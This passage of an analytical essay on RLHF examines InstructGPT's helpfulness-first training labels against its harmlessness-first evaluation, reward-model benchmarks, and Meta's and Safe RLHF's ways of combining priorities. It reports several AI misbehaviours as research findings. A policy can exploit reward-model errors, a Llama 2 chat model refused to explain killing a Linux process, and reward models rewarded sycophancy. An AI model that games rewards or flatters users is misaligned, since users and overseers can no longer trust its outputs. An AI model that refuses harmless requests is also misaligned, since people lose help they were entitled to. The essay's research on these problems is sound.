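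The experiment would need three rounds of labelling, because raters reverse some choices even when nothing has changed. They would label the pairs twice under the training priority and once under the evaluation priority. Let d₀ be the share of choices that differ between the first two rounds, and d₁ the share that differ between the training and evaluation priorities. If slips are independent and equally common on all pairs, the labels differ with probability d₀ where the priorities agree and 1 − d₀ on conflict pairs. With c as the conflict share, this gives

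$$d_1 = (1-c)\,d_0 + c\,(1-d_0), \qquad c = \frac{d_1 - d_0}{1 - 2d_0}$$

Suppose raters reverse 15% of their choices when they repeat the task and 20% when the priority changes. The conflict share is then about 7%. A developer who skipped the repeat round would see labels change on 20% of pairs and might attribute all of those changes to the new priority. The 7% estimate is weakened by its assumption that slips are equally common, since the rates varied so much between prompts in PluriHarms.

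The developer would next train a reward model on each set of labels and compare the two models on conflict pairs, where the two priorities favour different responses, since overall accuracy would hide most of the effect. If the models ranked the responses in these pairs in opposite orders, the change in instructions would have affected both the labels and the trained models. If they ranked them the same way, either the raters had not followed the change or the reward model had failed to learn it, and the developer could check the labels to find out which.

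Using language models as raters would make these experiments much cheaper. *AIR* (2025) compares six prompts for a language model that scores responses. Some contain no guidelines, some basic ones, and some detailed questions written for each user's request. These prompts vary the amount of guidance, but a developer could as easily vary which value comes first. The results might not apply to human raters, because a language model may follow a written ranking more literally than a tired contractor does. The experiment would therefore probably show the largest effect that a change of instructions could have.

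## Reading evaluation scores when the two priorities differ

The scores in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* are the main evidence about InstructGPT's split, since there are no two models trained under opposite priorities to compare. Those scores do not all follow the same priority, and some follow neither.

| Measurement | Result | Priority behind it |
|---|---|---|
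| Reward model's accuracy on raters whose labels it learned from | 72.4% | Training |
| Reward model's accuracy on raters left out of its training | 69.6% | Training |
| Reward-model score, used to choose models and prompts | – | Training |
| Raters prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | Evaluation |
| Raters prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt | 71 ± 4% | Evaluation |
| Invented details in tasks based on a supplied text | 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 | Neither (raters answered yes or no) |
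| Automatic tests of truthfulness, toxicity, bias and language skills | Mixed | Neither |

The accuracy figures come from the comparison data, so they measure how well the reward model predicts labels that put helpfulness first. Raters in the final evaluation also compared outputs, so the researchers could have checked how often the reward model agreed with them. That would have been an easy and fairly direct test of the difference between the two priorities, but the paper doesn't report this figure.

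### How the reward model chose the competition

The reward model affected the evaluation before any rater saw an output. The researchers used its scores to select the final supervised model, which was trained only on example responses. The largest version of that model was the fixed baseline in the main comparisons.

They chose the prompt for GPT-3 in the same way. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before the user's request, and the team used the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. They also used the score to choose checkpoints (saved stages of training) for two other models they compared with InstructGPT. These were versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version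 79% of the time.

The researchers thus used a reward model trained on helpfulness-first labels to choose several of the competitors, which raters later judged with truthfulness and harmlessness first. If another prompt would have made GPT-3 more truthful but slightly less helpful, they would probably have rejected it, and the 71% would overstate InstructGPT's lead. The distortion is likely small, partly because the FLAN model's score had levelled off well before the chosen checkpoint. The researchers also found that the reward-model score predicted human preferences better than the supervised models' loss on unseen examples did.

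For InstructGPT itself, the researchers chose among training runs using raters' scores from 1 to 7. The paper doesn't specify which instructions those raters followed. If they followed the evaluation instructions, the evaluation priority influenced the finished model, but only slightly, because the researchers were choosing among policies trained with the same reward model and tried just two learning rates at the largest model size.

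### What a win over GPT-3 leaves open

Raters who put truthfulness and harmlessness first preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. This could happen even if the reward model had not learned that priority, because GPT-3 may be worse on every value. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT's overcautious answer is more helpful and more truthful, so it wins under either priority.

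The win rate W combines two kinds of comparison:

$$W = (1-q)\,w_a + q\,w_c$$

Here q is the share of comparisons in which the two models' outputs form a conflict pair, w_c is InstructGPT's win rate on those pairs, and w_a is its win rate on all the others. If w_c were zero, InstructGPT could still win 85% of all comparisons, as long as q was no more than 15%. Against GPT-3 with a prompt, the limit on q is 29%. The published results are therefore compatible with InstructGPT losing every conflict pair.

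If conflict pairs are rare, the overall score hardly depends on them. If q were 0.07 and InstructGPT won 90% of the other pairs, its overall win rate would be 84% if it lost every conflict pair and 91% if it won every one. Nobody knows the true win rate on the other pairs, so readers can't tell from the published 85% whether InstructGPT lost or won the conflict pairs.

The 0.07 is again only a stand-in, based on the share of sensitive training prompts, and the researchers report no such share for the test prompts. A remark in their results suggests that serious harm seldom came up in the evaluation. They found that InstructGPT did better on four of the yes-or-no categories, but that the others, including harmful advice, violent content and the denigration of protected groups, occurred too rarely to show significant differences between models.

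Even a conflict pair can be misleading when the opponent is GPT-3. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT listed tactics. A rater who puts helpfulness first would pick InstructGPT's response. A rater following the evaluation rule should pick GPT-3's, because advice on theft is more than slightly harmful. But GPT-3 would win because it misinterpreted the request. A useful test of the priority needs an opponent that correctly interprets the request and refuses it.

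Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training team did. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the tastes of one small group. However, both groups compared it with the same weak baseline.

### Where the values agree and where they conflict

Several of InstructGPT's improvements are on requests where both priorities favour the same response. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Invented details make a summary less truthful and less useful, so training labels that put helpfulness first would discourage them too.

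The same applies to most of TruthfulQA, since people who ask a question generally want a true answer. By automatic scoring, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of questions and InstructGPT to 69%. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic measures had overstated the gains. The paper describes the improvement in human evaluations as small but significant. We learn little from either result about requests where the user wants a falsehood.

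The closest thing to a conflict test is an experiment on toxic language. The researchers gave each model 5,000 sentence openings to complete, with one of two instructions or none. One instruction asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, and the other for "maximally biased and offensive language". An automatic tool, the Perspective API, then scored how toxic the completions were. These are the averages for the largest models:

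| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, since obeying that instruction also avoids harm. When told to be offensive, a model cannot both obey the user and avoid harm, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The supervised model did not show this increase, which suggests that training against the reward model caused it. One would expect this if the reward model had learned to put helpfulness first.

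Still, the experiment can't distinguish a preference for obedience over harmlessness from a general improvement in following instructions. The supervised model may have been less offensive partly because it was worse at following them. The effect also varied with the size of the policy, although the researchers used the same reward model for all sizes. With the offensive instruction, the smallest InstructGPT scored 0.263, barely above the 0.250 of a GPT-3 of the same size. The middle one scored 0.512, higher than the largest. How a priority affects behaviour therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

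The Perspective API measures only toxicity, without weighing it against helpfulness. The evaluation instructions count biased language as harmful even when the user asks for it, although they make an exception for requested sexual or violent content. Raters following them should have marked down many of these completions. But the researchers report human ratings only for the respectful instruction and for no instruction, so there are no scores under the evaluation priority for the requests where the two priorities conflicted most.

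### The missing control

To find out what the split changed, the researchers would have needed a second InstructGPT from the same pipeline, with truthfulness and harmlessness first in the training labels as well. Both models should start from the same supervised model, so that only the comparisons differ. Raters would then compare the two models' outputs directly under each set of instructions. Of the four possible combinations of training and evaluation priority, the paper covers one:

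| Priority in training | Evaluated with helpfulness first | Evaluated with truthfulness and harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | Not reported | Published results |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness first | No such model | No such model |

Filling the "not reported" cell would require no new training. Raters could judge the existing outputs again, this time putting helpfulness first, which would show how much the 85% depends on the instructions. That dependence can be large, as when Anthropic's harmlessness scores fell after a new tie-break.

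It isn't obvious which model would win. If each did better under the priority it was trained for, the split made OpenAI's model worse by the standard OpenAI said it cared about. But the helpfulness-first model might win under both. Labels that put harmlessness first could have taught the other model to refuse innocent requests, as the researchers feared. Such a refusal is no safer than a good answer and much less helpful, so raters would reject it under the evaluation rule too. In that case, it would have been sensible to train for one priority and evaluate for another. A tie under both sets of instructions could mean that conflict pairs were too rare to matter.

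New labels would have been a bigger obstacle than computing power, because raters would have had to rank the responses to about 33,000 prompts again. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, which is less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. A smaller model and a sample of prompts that often put the two priorities in conflict would have reduced the work. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that more study is needed of how different instructions affect labels and, ultimately, a model's behaviour.

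### Objective mismatch

A priority split is one case of a wider problem that Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call *objective mismatch*. In RLHF, developers separately optimise or measure the reward model's fit to the labels, the policy's reward, and the finished model's evaluation scores. The problem arises when they assume that a policy with a higher reward will also do better in evaluations, although nobody has shown that it will.

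They take the term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program first learns to predict how its surroundings respond and then uses those predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor is not always the one that leads to the best actions. In RLHF, a mismatch can enter between any two of the three parts:

- Between reward model and policy, the policy may exploit errors in the scores. An example is text that earns a high reward without being of any use to the user.
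- Between reward model and evaluation, the labels may represent something other than what the finished model is for.
- Between policy and evaluation, training may damage abilities that the reward model never measured. Lambert and Calandra think this contributes least to the problem but is the easiest to see in a graph.

In one reported example, a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program.

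InstructGPT's split is a mismatch between the reward model and the evaluation. Unlike most mismatches, it was written into the instructions by the developer, so it would remain even if the reward model fitted its labels perfectly. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out labels, and they suggest looking for sources of mismatch in the remaining errors. Those errors wouldn't reveal a priority split, because the held-out labels follow the same instructions as the training labels. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, bring the reward and the policy closer together, but they wouldn't remove the split because the evaluation would still have its own instructions.

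### Benchmarks for reward models have priorities too

Every item in a public benchmark for reward models needs a correct answer, so when a request involves conflicting values, the benchmark's designers have to choose which value takes priority. Scores on those items are therefore not a neutral way to compare reward models.

Most items in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) consist of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The safety section has 740 items. The better response is a refusal in 490 of them, and in the other 250 it is an answer to a harmless request that contains an alarming word, like the question about the Linux process. If all items count equally, a reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 66% right, and one that always scored answers higher would get 34%.

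The separate parts are more informative than the total. These are the accuracies of three models:

| Model | Refuse dangerous requests | Refuse offensive requests | Answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

UltraRM's score on refusals reflects a consistent preference for the response that complies, since guessing would give 50%. Lambert and colleagues describe it as a model focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. A reward model that had faithfully learned InstructGPT's training priority would probably score similarly, and its poor safety score would reflect the instructions behind its labels rather than a failure to learn them.

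The same paper compares two versions of a chatbot called Zephyr that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. One version scored higher on safety (74.3 versus 61.0) but lower on ordinary chat (91.6 versus 95.3). The paper links the difference to the removal of refusals from the data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a later version, usually has one correct response and three incorrect ones per item, so guessing gives 25%. Its 450 safety items each have one response that at least partly declines and three that comply. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 100% on this section, and the result would not show that it also favors refusing harmless requests. A model that closely followed InstructGPT's training priority could score well below 25%.

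In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct response declines and mentions infections and scarring. InstructGPT's evaluation rule might not give such a clear answer, because a guide is much more helpful than a refusal and careful raters could disagree about whether the guide is more than slightly harmful.

Malik and colleagues tried to avoid such disputes by leaving out some debatable categories, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human, and by checking every safety item by hand. In another section, they avoided choosing a priority. Its items test whether a response obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers were unsure whether a poor response that obeys is better than a good one that doesn't. They therefore took all four responses from the same model to keep the general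 quality similar.

This was harder for safety, because most recent language models refused the harmful requests. To get enough compliant responses, the researchers included models with deliberately weak safeguards and used prompts that got around other models' safeguards. This may make the section easier than it looks, since a reward model could reject some of those responses because they are badly written rather than because they are harmful.

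In the June 2025 paper, the best reward model averaged 84.1 over the six sections and scored 96.7 on safety. All 21 leading models scored at least 88 on safety, while their scores for following precise instructions ranged from 35 to 66. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 1,263 items from *RewardBench 2* to test language models as judges.

An average score can hide large differences in how models perform on individual values. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The best Tulu model averaged 63.5 and the best Skywork model 66.7. But the Tulu model was 11 points better at recognising factual errors, and the Skywork model was 7 points better on safety. A developer who cares most about truthfulness should prefer the Tulu model despite its lower average.

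Even a benchmark with the right priority may not predict how well the trained policy performs. Across 113 reward models, average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly (0.87) with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 finished responses. The relationship mostly did not hold for policies trained with PPO. The researchers trained these policies from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks. Training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised this average to 60.2, while training with one that scored 72.9 raised it only to 54.5. Of the two, only the lower-scoring reward model came from the same starting model as the policy. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the performance of the policies trained with them. A developer who wants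 to know how a policy handles conflicts between values therefore has to test the policy itself on prompts that contain such conflicts.

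## Whose intent the reward model encodes

To test a policy on requests where values conflict, a developer must first decide which response is correct, and that depends on whose intent the policy should follow. A reward model encodes someone's intent to the extent that it ranks responses the way that person wants. On most pairs the user, the rater and the developer want the same ranking, so the labels fit all three intents. Only conflict pairs, where the rankings they want differ, can show whose intent the reward model encodes.

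The reward model could plausibly encode the user's intent as raters infer it, the developer's intent at the time of labelling, the developer's considered intent, or no single intent.

### Intentions, preferences and values

"Intent" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals an AI system could serve. The table applies them to the customer who wants an advertisement saying that a herbal tea cures migraine.

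| Goal | The system does what... | Advertisement it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the customer literally asks for | Compliant |
| Expressed intentions | the customer means | Compliant, since the customer means the claim |
| Revealed preferences | the customer's behaviour shows they prefer | Whichever kind the customer usually publishes |
| Informed preferences | the customer would want if rational and informed | Corrected, if knowing the facts would make the customer drop the claim |
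| Interests | is objectively good for the customer | Probably corrected, if the claim could bring a fine |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Corrected on most views, because readers with migraine count too |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites Gabriel's distinctions and describes its model as aligned to "the inferred user intention for simplicity", which is closest to expressed intentions. The paper's evaluation rule also counts harm to other people, property and institutions, which brings it closer to values. InstructGPT therefore changed the kind of goal between training and evaluation, as well as the weights of the three criteria.

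Gabriel thinks developers may have reason to limit the role of intentions, no matter how well a system follows them, because people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful.

### The user's intent, as raters infer it

InstructGPT's training procedure suits its stated target. Raters had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and their instructions to put helpfulness first meant acting on that. Raters also wrote roughly a fifth of the reward model's training prompts (6,623 of 33,207), so for those prompts someone on the team knew exactly what the writer wanted, though not necessarily the person who ranked the responses.

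For the other prompts, raters didn't see who had written them or why. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from what the user meant, and contractors tagged about 8% of the training prompts as ambiguous. "The user" can also mean either OpenAI's customers, who sent in the prompts, or those customers' own end users, a distinction the paper makes in section 5.2. A customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

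Raters may also reward answers that are convincing but inaccurate, which poorly serves users who want accurate ones. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* found that reward models trained on helpfulness labels did better on standard tests of helpfulness, but those trained on harmlessness labels did better on tests designed to penalise responses that look helpful but are imprecise, including tests of factual accuracy.

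The raters' ignorance matters less for openly harmful requests, where the user's intent may be unusually clear. A rater doesn't need to know the landlord to see that he wants his tenant frightened. Asking users themselves to rate responses would bring other problems. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers people who compare two responses while using a chatbot. They know their own subject better than hired raters do, but have no incentive to choose carefully and may pick at random.

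The labels therefore match the user's intent well when someone plainly asks for a threat or a falsehood, but poorly when the rater misses an error that the user would object to.

### The developer's intent at the time of labelling

Raters put the user's wishes first in the training labels only because OpenAI told them to. A rater following personal taste might have rejected the landlord's threatening letter. In section 5.2, the researchers say they were aligning the model to the raters' preferences, their own and, by proxy, OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases, and chose raters partly for agreeing with them.

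*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies and similarly concluded that development teams most likely choose the objectives on their employer's behalf, although this is undocumented in half the cases. Some developers give raters part of that authority by treating the raters' choices as the definition of the objectives. Chalkidis accepts that raters have substantial discretion but describes their behaviour as heavily "groomed" by guidelines and onboarding.

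InstructGPT's researchers said they cared more about the evaluation priority, but they could still have intended the reward model to learn the training priority. Similarly, a teacher may mark a first draft for its ideas alone and the final essay for accuracy too. The marks on the draft faithfully carry out one of the teacher's intentions, even if accuracy matters more in the end.

A harder problem is that the labels may not reflect the instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma used the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to compare responses. The paper then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Human raters also depart from their instructions, so the reward model reflects the developer's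 intent only to the extent that raters act on it. They probably did so most reliably when a request was openly harmful and the instruction settled the choice.

### The developer's considered intent

One could also treat the reward model as a rough measure of what OpenAI wanted on reflection. The researchers admitted that their training priority was a simplification, and they asked raters to consider truthfulness and harm as part of what users implicitly want. Five months after the preprint, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described InstructGPT as trained to follow both explicit instructions and implicit intent "such as truthfulness, fairness, and safety". Most pairs have the same winner under either priority, so a reward model trained on labels that put helpfulness first still learns much of what a developer who puts truthfulness first would want.

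The training labels err in only one direction. If raters followed their instructions, every label on a conflict pair favoured the response that the considered priority ranks lower. The only exceptions would come from raters who were more cautious than the instructions required. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore be accurate on other pairs and still be a bad guide to the considered priority on conflict pairs.

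In conflict pairs, the loss trains the reward model against preferring the truthful response on the kinds of request that raters labelled. The model might still prefer the truthful response on kinds they never labelled, by generalising from the many other training pairs in which the truthful response wins.

Gabriel points out that to align a system with what people would want if they were rational and informed, a developer has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. Aligning a system with the developer's considered intent requires a similar filter, and InstructGPT's training had none that turned helpfulness-first labels into truthfulness-first ones. In the same post, OpenAI concedes that the models were not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

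The considered intent did enter the project through the evaluation, and this is another possible answer. But it describes the project rather than the reward model, so it is the weakest of the four answers as an account of what the reward model learned.

### A statistical summary of the raters' choices

We can say that the reward model summarises the choices of about 40 people without guessing at anyone's intent, because the loss rewards only agreement with their labels. In section 5.2 the researchers describe the target as the preferences of a particular set of raters, shaped by their instructions, by being paid, and by who paid them. They add in discussing limitations that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree. For example, if a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

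Labels are not enough to identify a single intent behind them. Gabriel cites a known problem in inferring goals from behaviour, called degeneracy, in which many different reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal at any moment. He also notes that behaviour reveals little about situations people seldom face, such as emergencies, even though these may matter morally. Conflict pairs could pose the same problem if they are rare in the data.

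Reward models can learn an individual rater's preferences. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate reward model on each of five raters' scores for research ideas. Two of the raters were PhD researchers and three were language models. For every rater, the model trained on that rater's scores best predicted the rater's choices between ideas. InstructGPT trained its reward model on pooled labels from its raters, so the model could learn only a blend of their preferences.

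Calling the reward model a summary explains little, because any model fitted to data summarises the data. A summary of choices that people made under an instruction can also contain the instruction, just as a record of a referee's decisions contains the rules of the game. The reward model also has to score responses to prompts that nobody labelled, so it needs some general pattern, such as "give the user what they asked for".

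Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for patterns of this kind. They took Anthropic's harmlessness labels and a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. The researchers then gave each principle c a weight w_c, chosen so that

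$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

came as close as possible to the share of conflicts between c and c′ in which raters sided with c. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with principles as the competitors instead of responses. The weights give a ranking of principles for the human raters, and the same method gives one for any model that compares responses.

The researchers measured how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from the human raters. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

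| Model | Pairs of principles in the opposite order |
|---|---|
| Reward models trained on the labels | 14–21% |
| Language models before training with those reward models | 39–69% |
| The same language models after training | 44–71% |

The reward models thus reproduced much of the raters' order of priority, not just a set of unconnected choices. Training did not bring the language models closer to that order. However, Buyl and colleagues asked each language model which of two responses was better and did not analyse its own writing, which could follow a different order.

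Their results also give some support to the view that the labels reflect no single intent. When no two principles conflicted, the human raters still chose against the principles in 29% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14% in the other dataset. These figures depend partly on GPT-4o's judgment of what each principle favoured, but many labels still seem to have followed no principle on the list.

A reward model may also reflect more than its raters' preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists presumptions behind reward models, including that they contain only the preferences in the data collected for them. InstructGPT's reward model began as a language model already trained on a great deal of other text, and some of what it learned there could influence its scores.

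The summary is the safest general description because it is true whatever the raters did. When users openly asked for something harmful or false, the labels probably followed the developer's instruction to defer to the user. In those cases, the user's intent and the developer's instruction lead to the same ranking.

### Is a deliberate split a fault?

Little has been published about the split. Chalkidis quotes both of InstructGPT's priorities but doesn't say whether he thinks they should have matched. There are reasonable arguments for and against matching them.

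One argument for using different priorities is that raters can then notice during evaluation what the training priority neglected. An evaluation that repeats the training priority can't show that the priority was bad, which is how OpenAI's user trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o update failed.

An evaluation can be an independent check without changing the target, just as an examiner can set new questions and bring in a second marker while testing the same subject. InstructGPT's evaluation changed the target but kept most of the same raters. Pairs where the two priorities conflict barely affect the win rate it reported. To check the training priority, it would have needed to report results for those pairs separately.

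A better defence is that development happens in stages. A model has to interpret requests correctly before it can be taught which ones to decline, and GPT-3 often misinterpreted them. OpenAI describes its alignment research as iterative and empirical, meaning that it tries to align current systems to learn which techniques work and where they fail. On this view, it was sensible to start by training for helpfulness, while the evaluation reflected the eventual goal. The researchers planned to train refusals next.

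Gabriel gives a reason for caution about such plans. He questions the "simple thesis" that developers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later, because he suspects that the methods they choose may limit which values they can encode. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximise a quantity, but it may be harder to make it guarantee rights, which can't easily be traded off against benefits to other people. InstructGPT's training likewise maximises a single score. Later labels could make a threat to a tenant lose more points, but a sufficiently useful threat might still get the highest score.

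The case against the split is that OpenAI trained a model towards a target its own researchers ranked second. Optimisation makes this worse than a gap in the data that favours neither priority, because when the two priorities conflict, a policy that scores higher is further from what the researchers said they wanted. A first stage that stays in the laboratory does little damage, but OpenAI made models trained on these labels the default for its customers before it had trained models to refuse.

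The people harmed are often not users. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on the wishes of a single operator, and that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences, goals and well-being. The interests of the landlord's tenant do not affect the training labels, and count only when raters judge the finished model by a standard that includes harm to others.

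In Section 5.2, the researchers acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They include the broader population among those with a stake in the model and say that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once. They don't claim that they, their raters or their customers are the right source of preferences. They suggest, as one option, training models that different groups can adapt to their own values, but note that a model adapted to one group could still affect people outside that group.

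A split between training and evaluation priorities is easier to defend when the developer discloses it, because outsiders can then interpret the scores. OpenAI disclosed the split for InstructGPT. Chalkidis found no mention in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and later models of how the company prioritised conflicting objectives. Readers of those documents can't tell whether the training and evaluation priorities matched, differed on purpose or differed by accident.

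On balance, the split seems defensible as a temporary stage of research and much less so as the basis of a product.

### What would separate the four answers

Each answer makes a different prediction about conflict pairs, so a developer with access to the data could test them.

| If the reward model encodes... | On conflict pairs, one should find that... | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent | it agrees with the people who wrote the prompts | Prompt writers often prefer the response it scores lower |
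| The developer's intent at labelling | new labels under the opposite instruction reverse its ranking, even on kinds of request that raters never labelled | The ranking stays the same, or reverses only on prompts close to the labelled ones |
| The developer's considered intent | it agrees with labels made under the evaluation priority more than half the time | It agrees with them less than half the time |
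| No single intent | its ranking varies with the team of raters and from topic to topic | Different teams with the same instructions produce the same ranking |

The test of considered intent requires the least work because it only compares the existing reward model's scores with the labels from the final evaluation. To find the conflict pairs in that evaluation, some raters would also have to label the responses under the training priority.

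To separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the raters, a developer could have two teams label the same pairs under both priorities and train four reward models. Suppose these models prefer the compliant response on the following shares of conflict pairs (the numbers are invented):

| | Helpfulness first | Truthfulness and harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 85% | 20% |
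| Team B | 80% | 30% |

Changing the instructions moves the result by 65 points for one team and 50 for the other, while changing the team moves it by 5 or 10. The developer's instructions would explain most of the ranking. If changing the team moved the result by 50 points and changing the instructions moved it by 10, the reward model would mainly encode who did the rating. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of left-out raters only slightly less accurately than those of the raters they were trained on, but that drop was averaged over all pairs and could have been much larger on conflict pairs.

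Comparing the reward model with the prompt writers is harder, because a developer would have to go back to customers soon after they wrote their prompts. The developer should ask for their preference twice, before and after pointing out any false or harmful content. If a tea seller drops the migraine claim on learning that it is false, the seller's informed preference was for the corrected advertisement all along, and a reward model that favours the compliant version has captured only what the seller asked for. If the seller keeps the claim, they wanted the falsehood, and the reward model has their intent right.

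## Ways to make training and evaluation use the same priority

The simplest way to avoid a priority split is to give raters the same instructions for training labels and evaluation. A new project can do this easily if the developer already knows which priority it wants. Developers often find out only after the labels reflect the old priority, as Anthropic did with evasive responses. They can then relabel everything or use a method that keeps the priority somewhere easier to change than the labels.

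### Two reward models and a switch

Meta took the second course for its 2023 chat models. In *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers describe collecting more than a million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. They trained one reward model for each value, then combined the two scores with a rule:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

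The safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h both range from 0 to 1. The researchers tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses and used only the safety score for those. For all other prompts, they used the helpfulness score unless the safety score fell below the threshold. They then rescaled the result for PPO.

Suppose the request for a tea advertisement has no tag, and the two reward models give these invented scores:

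| Advertisement | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined, threshold 0.15 | Combined, threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Corrected | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raising the threshold reverses the ranking without any new labels, although the developer still has to train the policy again.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone. Much therefore depends on which prompts are tagged, and whoever decides that also sets the priority.

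Some of the priority also stayed in the labels. The researchers left out every safety comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response. Changing the threshold can't restore those pairs. The two reward models were also less separate than the design suggests, since each learned partly from labels for the other value. The helpfulness model predicted 62.8% of safety labels correctly, close to the safety model's 64.5%. On helpfulness labels, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model scored 56.2%.

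Meta's human evaluators rated helpfulness and safety separately, so neither takes priority in the published results. This avoids an explicit mismatch between training and evaluation priorities, but a reader who combines the results may weigh the two quite differently than the switching rule does. The researchers caution that an evaluation with different instructions could give different results.

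### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the switch between priorities with a limit on harm. Raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model C, which gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

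The policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a limit set by d:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

In practice, training maximises R − λC while adjusting the multiplier λ. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which gives harm more weight, and falls when the policy is safely within the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. Suppose the compliant tea advertisement has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and the corrected one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. Their totals are 3 − λ and 2 + 2λ, so the corrected advertisement scores higher once λ exceeds one third.

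The researchers also tried seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved one value at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The researchers added new adversarial prompts after the first round, which may account for part of the drop.

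Separate questions also made the raters' job easier. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Training a policy with a reward model based on the overall preferences made the policy clearly more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The developer sets d directly, but λ depends on the training prompts. If many of the prompts are dangerous requests, the average cost rises, and λ rises with it. Changing the other prompts can therefore change the trade-off on the tea advertisement, even if d stays the same. An evaluation that compares pairs of responses can then stop matching the training priority.

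The limit also applies only to the average. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the one very harmful response. Developers could also copy the limit with the wrong sign. Dai and colleagues' formula requires an average cost of at most −d, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) requires at most d, so reusing a positive d from their formula in the newer one would loosen the limit.

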